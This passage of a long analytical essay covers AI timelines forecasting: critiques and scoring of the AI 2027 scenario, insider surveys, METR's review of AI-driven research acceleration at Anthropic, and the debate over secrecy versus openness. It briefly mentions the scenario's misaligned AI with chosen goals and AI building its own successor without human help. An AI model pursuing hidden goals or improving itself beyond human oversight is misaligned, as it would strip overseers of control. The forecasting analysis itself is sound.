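The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* rejected most of the criticisms but reported that fixing the problems the two had found moved the simpler model's median, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Correcting one bug titotal found accounted for nine of the 27 months. On the disputed curve, the team cited the argument about infinite horizons and concluded that it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight, not less.

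They also disagreed about what a flawed model is good for. titotal had seen people base life decisions on "shoddy toy models". The team replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that someone deciding whether to go to law school is guessing about AGI even if she never writes down a number. I side with the team on publishing the model and with titotal on how it was presented.

 

A rough model is better than none, but readers can allow for its weaknesses only if the write-up describes the program accurately.

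For the second half of 2027, AI 2027 estimates that human researchers would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence without AI's help, then compresses this work into roughly one year. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman objected that every part of the research would have to speed up by a similar amount, about 250-fold by his reading. If even 1% of the work stayed at its old speed, the whole could go no more than 100 times faster. Greenblatt replied that AIs better than the best researchers would leave no tasks that only humans could do, but he accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments might still hold them back.

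### A most likely year that people read as a forecast

The title of AI 2027 caused the most lasting confusion. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the year its authors thought most likely, or close to it, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten on the first day that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, faster than about four in five possible futures.

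The medians were later partly because a story built from the most likely events leaves out unlikely interruptions. The AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and a wave of public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A writer who picks the likelier outcome each time includes none of them, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 66% (1 − 0.7³).

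Max Harms made the same point that April in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He compared the team's method of imagining the most plausible next step to planning a building project, which almost always takes longer than planned. He predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished the team had warned of this more visibly.

The warnings were in a footnote, the launch post and interviews. On 22 November 2025 the team added a paragraph to the scenario's opening page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. The press still misreported their views, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed examples from the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Others confused mode and median, as the Washington Post did, or took the default setting on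 the team's website, which used Lifland's numbers, for Kokotajlo's opinion. The team changed the default and conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. The journalists made mistakes, but it was predictable that people would remember the year in the title.

### Scoring the story

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, they calculated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 50% means half the predicted speed. The AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65%, and a note added in July raised this to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. The table combines results from both rounds.

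| Subject | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Chinese models' lag in mid-2026 | About six months | About four months on one index |
| China's government starts merging its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |
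| Leading company secure against criminal hackers and insiders | Mid-2026 | Not achieved, in the authors' view |

The single percentage depends on how the predictions are averaged and which ones are included. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August the authors removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, for which the scenario had predicted much too fast progress. Part of the rise since February may come from removing them. The faulty graph also made the forecast look worse. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the graph showed.

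AI 2027's largest measured error was in predicting that more Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem. The survey its authors chose to track this showed no increase. They wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, since AI was plainly more prominent than a year before.

The plot of AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about China. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership nationalises AI research in mid-2026 and builds a vast data centre beside a nuclear power plant. Harms had doubted this from the start, because he thought governments usually change their minds gradually and China was content to follow closely behind. The error matters for the rest of the story because fear of China is a large part of why OpenBrain doesn't slow down.

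Some outsiders were more impressed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed the latest dates to the original model, found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, but its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) described an unnerving number of parallels with real events. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become a formidable hacker as a by-product of getting better at code, as Agent-1 does in the story, and Anthropic had withheld it from general release. A looser parallel was between OpenBrain sidelining individual employees who sympathise with AI safety and the Pentagon blacklisting Anthropic as a whole. Some parallels are to be expected when someone searches a long story for them. FutureSearch moved its forecast by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

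### Vividness against checkability

Every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario contains twenty events, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is 12%. Lifland acknowledged this trade-off. For example, the team had to choose a specific set of goals for its misaligned AI, and he recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

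Readers tend to rate a detailed story as more probable than its bare outline, because the details make it easier to imagine. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 is memorable, but it isn't evidence that Agent-2 will exist. Such details could leave a reader more confident in the 2027 date than any of the scenario's authors were.

A detailed scenario can change the mind of a reasonable person who dismissed short timelines because she couldn't see how AI might get from chatbots to superintelligence in a few years. It removes that objection by describing a possible path. AI 2027 aimed for little more than this, since it was meant to move people towards "maybe it could happen soon". Most AI safety researchers had less to learn from it, because it mostly gave a story and a name to something they already believed. Harms noted that the forecasts on Metaculus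 and the prediction market Manifold already peaked around the end of 2027, with medians in 2031.

There is little evidence that people acted on *AI 2027* alone. Although titotal reported that people had made life decisions based on the scenario, a governance researcher wrote in *The practical value of flawed models* that colleagues had made career choices partly because of short timelines but not, as far as the writer knew, because of *AI 2027* alone.

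The details that make the scenario persuasive also let people catch its mistakes. Critics found the bugs because the team had published its code, and anyone can see that China has not done what the scenario said it would. A forecast that AI might advance quickly and alarm governments would have been too vague to correct. But the checks so far cover only the years that are easier to forecast. The AI 2027 text that Manuel reposted on the EA Forum says that the forecast through 2026 relies heavily on straight trend lines, and that from 2027, when AI begins to speed up its own development, events could plausibly run about five times slower or faster. One of the team's bets will directly test this later part of the forecast. Diego Basch wins $100 if no company has a superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and pays $100 if one does.

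## Information from inside AI companies

The later chapters of *AI 2027* depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the earliest evidence of that appears inside AI companies. Their staff use models that nobody else has and see the experiments that fail. Outsiders learn about this from company leaders' predictions, staff surveys, measurements the companies publish, and private conversations.

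### Leaders' predictions

Chief executives of AI companies know how their next models are doing in training and how much computing power their companies will have next year. They also have to win over investors, customers and recruits, who would like to hear that the technology is about to succeed. And people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to found an AI company.

Anthropic and its head, Dario Amodei, predicted AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called it unclear how likely they thought this was, since only some of their wording, such as "we expect", implied better than even odds. It forecast that events would clearly refute their prediction by mid-2027. For early 2027, it forecast less advanced AI that would make research engineering about twice as fast and usually succeed at tasks that take an engineer a full day.

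Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He called this a reluctant view and based it on public information. Readers can therefore check his reasoning, but not how far his work at Anthropic influenced which public facts he found convincing.

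In November 2026 Anthropic made a similar claim in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI plausibly be the cause. The claim might attract investors, but investors can sue over a misleading filing, so it probably deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast.

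### What staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
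| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of own working hours AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' hours | 75% |
| AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can already do. They also agreed that unemployment will be higher if AI does more of their own work. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the two groups share a theory of the labour market but have had different experiences of AI. When the researchers fed the answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% using the staff's answers and 5.4% using the public's.

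Experience is a reasonable explanation, since staff have watched several generations of models improve up close. But people who already expected fast progress were also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and staff hear each other's opinions every day. The survey can't separate these effects because nobody asked the same people before they joined. The 1,334 answers are also far from independent.

Companies also use staff opinion as evidence about safety. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this argument rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the formal tests had become too easy for the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, had framing problems, and relied on a kind of question that people find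 hard to answer accurately. If staff had overrated AI's help, the model would have looked more dangerous, so that bias would not explain why their answers supported Anthropic's argument that it was safe.

### Whether people can tell how much AI speeds them up

METR had tested such self-reports in a 2025 trial that compared how long 16 experienced open-source developers took to complete their tasks with and without AI. According to *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), the developers were 19% slower with AI but thought it had sped them up. On average, they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

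METR repeated the experiment with the tools of late 2025. METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. But METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Others were running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task was no longer a very useful measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method unreliable for these reasons.

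METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard hardly matters, the time saved exaggerates the benefit. Anthropic found something similar among its own engineers, who were completing tasks they used to neglect.

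Even the lower estimates may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The sample was weak because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

The 2025 result is poor evidence of how much AI helps in late 2026, because the models have changed greatly. It does show that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hinders.

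### Internal measurements

Companies also have records of what their AI systems do, which avoid some of these problems. For example, a company can count how often its AI finishes the research tasks that staff give it. But staff choose those tasks, so the success rate can rise without any improvement in the AI if they learn to avoid tasks it usually fails. If they give it harder tasks as they come to trust it, the rate will understate the improvement. Companies also choose which of these figures outsiders see.

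Anthropic's records raise a different problem, which is how to turn activity into progress. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, reports that its AI agents work six times as many hours as its employees. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026. METR (2026) used this to estimate the uplift to researchers' work as a whole:

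U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

U is the overall uplift, g is the speed-up in coding alone, and M is the factor by which code output increases, which is 8. The weight β reflects how much coding matters to research, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. When σ is 1, the formulas simplify to M = g and U = g^β. If coding and other work have equal weight (β = 1/2), the overall uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

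The overall uplift barely depends on σ. It would be 2.7 at σ = 0.5 and 2.9 at σ = 2, although the coding speed-up needed would fall from 23-fold to 4.8-fold. However, the calculation assumes that the additional code is as useful as the old code, and people may write more wasteful code when writing it takes little effort. Thomas Kwa, who led the work on time horizons, did the analysis and noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

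### Private conversation

An employee can tell a friend things that would never appear in a company report, such as that a new model is disappointing or that a colleague has stopped writing code. The friend learns more than the public does but usually can't quote the remark or check it. Someone with startling news also has more reason to mention it than someone whose project is going as expected. A newcomer who hears the same story from three people may mistake it for three independent reports.

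Private information can also make forecasts more cautious. When Kokotajlo estimated how fast AI's help with coding was growing, Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that it doubled about every three and a half months. According to Lifland and colleagues, he chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that growth was slower. He also used Greenblatt's private estimate that AI made AI research labour 1.7 times as productive. Greenblatt works at a nonprofit, so a reader can't tell how much of that estimate came from people inside AI companies.

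### How a staff survey becomes a date

These estimates went into a simple model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the model tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

uplift after t months = 1 + (starting uplift − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the amount of uplift above 1, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

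The starting uplift of 2 was a compromise between Anthropic's April survey, which gave an average of 4, and METR's late-2025 trial, which implied only 1.04 to 1.2. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound. With a starting uplift of 4, the amount above 1 would have to grow only from 3 to 19, which would take about 13 months.

| Starting uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
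|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's trial, new recruits | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2 | METR's trial, returning developers | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The forecast date therefore differs by up to two and a half years depending on whether a forecaster relies on Anthropic's staff survey or METR's timed measurements. The lowest starting points are surely out of date, since they describe the tools of late 2025. The survey figure is probably too high. In METR's first trial, developers thought their work took about two-thirds of the time it actually took. Correcting for the same error would reduce a reported uplift of 4 to about 2.7 and put the forecast date at January 2028.

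The doubling time relies on the same surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. Lifland and colleagues argued that bias alone can't explain this growth unless the bias was also growing. The argument is good if the surveys are comparable, but those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 covered fewer than 20 people each, and the one for Anthropic's Mythos model was a Slack poll of 130. Some of the change may come from asking different people, and some from staff becoming more excited as they discussed the new model with each other.

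The wording of the question also matters. In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, one participant said that asking about "current work acceleration" is relatively useless because AI changes which work a company does.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside investigation was very valuable because self-reports had obvious weaknesses. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. METR was allowed to read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's central estimate in that version as just under twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a speed-up of more than twofold was plausible. From one of its leading indicators, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times.

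Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is also two, so the company had a reason to prefer a figure just below that, whereas the usual worry is that AI companies exaggerate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

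METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

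The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
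| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

Anthropic made roughly two years' progress in one year, about twice the old pace. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is not real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

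METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, they had put the chance of an effect this large by November below 4%, and they brought their forecasts forward within days.

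A 1.7-fold or twofold acceleration implies a much larger uplift to the researchers themselves. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, estimated the size of that uplift. She reasoned that progress comes from training compute and better software. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, tripling output takes nine times as much labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. Cotra allowed for a range of four to nine, then raised her estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as research speeds up.

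Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, which she thought matched her own estimate of ten surprisingly well. I give this agreement little weight because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and METR's own research shows how unreliable such reports are. Her estimate is also far above the 2.8 that Kwa's method gives for the second quarter. Both can be right only if the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubled about every two months between the two periods. The raw staff surveys imply the same rate, but Kokotajlo had thought it much too fast.

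### What the redactions leave uncertain

METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

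An outsider can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks have been rising faster than before, though this is hard to establish from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that reading. The finding is also more credible because it surprised the people who made it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

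The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is much harder to judge, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure. Mowshowitz took the redactions to mean that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

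Outsiders also cannot tell from the report whether progress will keep accelerating. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers at a single company. Anyone who uses the 80% figure in a forecast relies on METR's judgement, because METR was not free to show how it reached that number.

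## Secrecy or open discussion of short timelines

Anthropic said it had redacted METR's evidence because the evidence could accelerate other developers. AI safety researchers had been giving a similar reason for their own silence since at least 2018. Some would not say when they expected AGI, and others gave a date but did not explain their reasons.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

An argument for short timelines can also serve as advice on how to build AGI. If a researcher expects AGI soon because she has noticed that two existing techniques would work well together, somebody may try combining them once she publishes her reasoning. A LessWrong administrator who worked at MIRI made this argument in 2019, and thought it had been sensible to keep secret whether nuclear weapons were possible.

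Leaving out the technical details may not be enough, because people can infer them from a strategy. Another comment in the same discussion gave the Space Shuttle as an example. The American government justified it as a way to save money, but the figures didn't support this, so the Soviet Union assumed that it had a secret purpose and built its own version. The Shuttle had no secret purpose, but if it had, the Soviets might have discovered it by asking themselves what the Americans knew.

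Announcing that AI is close may also attract people who want to build it. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a 2018 talk that was kept confidential for this reason. The speakers feared that others would conclude that AI was worth getting into without also concluding that it was dangerous. A later commenter on the EA Forum worried that investors might accept short timelines, care little about catastrophe and invest heavily in the race to build AI.

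A researcher who had shared this worry and published a paper on the subject replied that it didn't seem to have come true. Almost all venture capital firms were too small to invest in the leading AI companies, so they wanted to back start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Nvidia's share price had not visibly jumped when the paper came out. In the researcher's experience, people who took short timelines seriously nearly always came to worry about the risk too. But the researcher admitted that the people who got in touch were probably not representative, and some people expect AI to transform the economy and welcome it. When former Epoch AI staff founded a company that critics accused of speeding up AI, a defender said the founders expected abundance and did not find the case for AI risk strong.

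A public date can also turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky thought the title of *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, and he had long told people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". A member of the scenario's team answered that the team would probably have changed the title if he had complained in time. Another commenter thought the title hardly mattered, arguing that nobody would hold the date against the team if AI had plainly stopped being a normal technology by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have protected the team's credibility if it hadn't.

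### MIRI stops publishing by default

MIRI made this kind of caution a policy in November 2018, when its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first AI research group to stop openly publishing all its findings.

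MIRI was working on what Soares called deconfusion, which means learning to think about a topic without talking nonsense. He used two comparisons to explain why this work might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower bounds, makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI should spread its ideas as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic, but publishing them might help people build dangerous AI if they resembled probability theory, and MIRI couldn't tell in advance which they would resemble.

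Soares also had practical reasons for secrecy. MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Explaining half-formed ideas took a lot of time, and few outsiders used them. But he also expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge researchers, it would give and receive less help, and donors would be less able to tell whether its work deserved support.

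The policy covered research results in general, and short timelines weakened the case for it. Soares reasoned that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how people built it, so publishing them would do less harm. Many of his colleagues thought short timelines were at least plausible, but they disagreed with each other, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

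### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published the essay "The AI Timelines Scam". It begins with an unnamed AI organisation that says AGI will probably arrive within 20 years, and that many of its reasons are secret because they would help other people build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

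An organisation that keeps its reasons for short timelines secret tells sceptics that the reasons are dangerous to share. It could say this whether its reasons were excellent, mistaken or imaginary, and a sceptic can't check whether they are dangerous without seeing them. She could wait to see whether AGI arrives, but that might take 20 years.

How much the statement should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely organisations with good evidence are to make it than those without. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the organisation has good evidence. If organisations with good evidence make such a statement 80% of the time and those without it 40% of the time, hearing it should double her odds from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33%. If both kinds are equally likely to make it, her probability should stay at 20%.

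Taylor argued that organisations without good evidence still have plenty of reason to claim short timelines, because predicting near dates attracts funding. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project won €1.3 billion from the European Union, though many people considered it a failure as early as 2013. Fear of a rival also attracts funding. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and alarmed American companies formed a research consortium in response. The Japanese project fizzled out ten years later. The New York Times reported that some American scientists privately thought colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get more government funding.

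Taylor also thought the field discouraged criticism. AI researchers shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked their methods in 1965, and more recent researchers criticised the sceptic Gary Marcus for offering no alternative to deep learning. She reported that a well-regarded person in AI risk had advised her not to write publicly about the technical arguments, because getting people to think them through might bring AGI closer. She did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than 20 years away, and she blamed most of the distortion on motivated reasoning rather than conscious lies.

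One EA Forum reader guessed that the unnamed organisation was MIRI. The description does not fit MIRI's published position well, since Soares had reported disagreement about timelines and had not based the case for secrecy on AGI being near. But Taylor had a similar complaint about working there. She wrote in *Occupational Infohazards* that MIRI's security practices hid the information needed to judge whether those practices were necessary. Soares, responding to an earlier account of hers, thought she was describing her memories truthfully, but he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him.

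### The replies to Taylor

Scott Alexander objected to calling unconscious bias a "lie" or a "scam". He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. He thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about biases towards long timelines, and if so, this one should not change readers' minds. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Another commenter pointed out that nonprofits and universities have incentives too, since people seek their guidance when a technology sounds dangerous.

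One commenter described the bias towards long timelines. Many researchers had lived through "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew, and they feared another one if the hype collapsed. Long timelines seemed scientifically respectable to them. The commenter linked to statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and other famous researchers that AGI was far away. Taylor accepted that there was pressure towards mainstream opinions, but said she could not have written an equally compelling essay about that pressure without lying.

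The LessWrong administrator thought secrecy also made the public debate misleading. If people with dangerous arguments for short timelines keep quiet while people with arguments for long timelines publish, readers will see a debate tilted towards long timelines. A researcher who could answer Taylor only by explaining how to build something would seem to have no answer.

Taylor replied that such a researcher can still argue in general terms or from historical cases. Taylor said he can also show his evidence to someone whom both he and his critics trust, and that person can tell the critics how dangerous it is. The administrator doubted that such people were easy to find, but METR later played roughly this role when it read Anthropic's private risk report.

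Taylor's conclusion that people were "being duped into believing a lie" looks less plausible now than when she wrote it. Six years later, one commenter wrote that AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated it. This doesn't undermine her argument about secret reasons, because an organisation can be right about AGI without giving outsiders any way to know it.

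### Reasons for openness

One of Taylor's readers listed what the field loses when it has no good public discussion of timelines. Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong, and so to work on the wrong problems. They waste effort rediscovering each other's arguments and working out whom to trust. They find it harder to coordinate, and other AI researchers take them less seriously. The reader added that the less likely a secret argument is to be right, the less harm it can do, and that most attempts to predict the future are wrong.

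Publication also helps to catch errors. Outsiders found bugs in the *AI 2027* team's code that would probably have remained if the team had only told friends its dates.

Openness also gives people time to prepare. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that anyone who believes in very short timelines should say so loudly, so that others can act with urgency and correct the forecaster if AGI doesn't arrive. Governments need the reasons for a forecast as well as the date, because an official who wants money for testing AI systems will have to defend the request to colleagues, and saying that people at the companies are worried is a weak defence.

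Forecasters can publish a timeline without publishing anything dangerous. The reader who listed the downsides suggested that they give their full probability distribution, explain the general reasons behind it, and state how much of it comes from arguments they won't share. Soares did part of this in 2021. The preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a partly redacted transcript, quotes him giving about an 85% chance that AGI will arrive by 2070. One of his reasons was that AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go, which anyone can dispute but nobody could use to build AGI.

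Some arguments stay private only because publishing takes time. Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson had the basic model for his successor to Cotra's forecast by December 2021, according to someone who helped build it. The report came out two months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The same person recalled a year of adding features, collecting feedback and checking results, which suggests that Open Philanthropy was not just waiting for short timelines to become respectable. Short timelines can also discourage writing. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center describes how someone who expects AGI within two years might feel that there is no time to write papers.

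### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can also silence people for reasons that have little to do with safety. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

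After journalists revealed the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise. In June, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the companies not to use such agreements to block criticism about risks.

Ordinary confidentiality stops a former employee from describing an unreleased model. OpenAI's agreement also restricted opinions, such as the view that the company was not ready for AGI. Until May 2024, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or had signed the agreement. Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him a fortune, which is strong evidence that he was sincere. His refusal is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because sincere people with access to secrets can still forecast badly.

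### How a belief spreads without its evidence

When an insider seems alarmed but won't explain why, listeners have to guess the reason, and they may infer more than the insider believes. The LessWrong administrator compared timelines to Lyme disease, where even a 5% chance of having it may be a good reason to act. Similarly, a researcher might think AGI within ten years is fairly unlikely but devote nearly all her effort to that possibility because it is the most urgent. Friends who see only what she works on will conclude that she expects AGI within ten years.

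A belief that spreads without the reasons for it is also hard to correct. Suppose an engineer sees a startling test result and tells a friend only that AI is moving faster than people realise. The friend tells five others. A month later the engineer discovers that a bug produced the result, and she lengthens her timeline again. She might tell the friend, but the five others never heard about the result, so they have no reason to connect the bug with what they now believe.

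The less a forecaster discloses, the fewer ways other people have of checking the forecast.

| What outsiders receive | What they can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rumour that insiders expect AGI soon | Almost nothing | The confidential talk of 2018 |
| A date, with secret reasons | Whether the date proves right, perhaps decades later | The organisation in Taylor's essay |
| A probability and general reasons | The general reasons | Soares's 85% by 2070 |
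| A summary by someone who saw the evidence | That person's independence and track record | METR's redacted review |
| The model, data and code | The whole calculation, though its inputs may still be guesses | The *AI 2027* timelines model |

### From private talks to public forecasts

Much of the discussion became more public between 2024 and 2026. Aschenbrenner published an essay series in 2024 about what Silicon Valley insiders were saying to each other, and METR's chart and *AI 2027* came out the next spring. By November 2026, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that its research might soon accelerate dramatically.

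MIRI changed too, turning towards policy and public outreach in 2024. A commenter on its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed this, reasoning that if researchers couldn't make AI safe quickly enough, somebody had to slow AI down. By the time of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI had published and publicised a book, which it had never tried before. An organisation can hardly seek public support for slowing AI down while keeping its alarm private. The worry about attracting competitors was probably also a much weaker reason for secrecy by then, since ChatGPT had already drawn in the companies and investors that the speakers of 2018 had hoped not to alert.

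Companies still withhold much of the evidence from their newest models and own research. Their motives are harder to judge than MIRI's were in 2018, because MIRI had no product to protect. When Anthropic withholds information that could help other developers, it may be slowing a dangerous race, protecting its lead, or both.

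## Surveys of the community, and how their results feed back into belief

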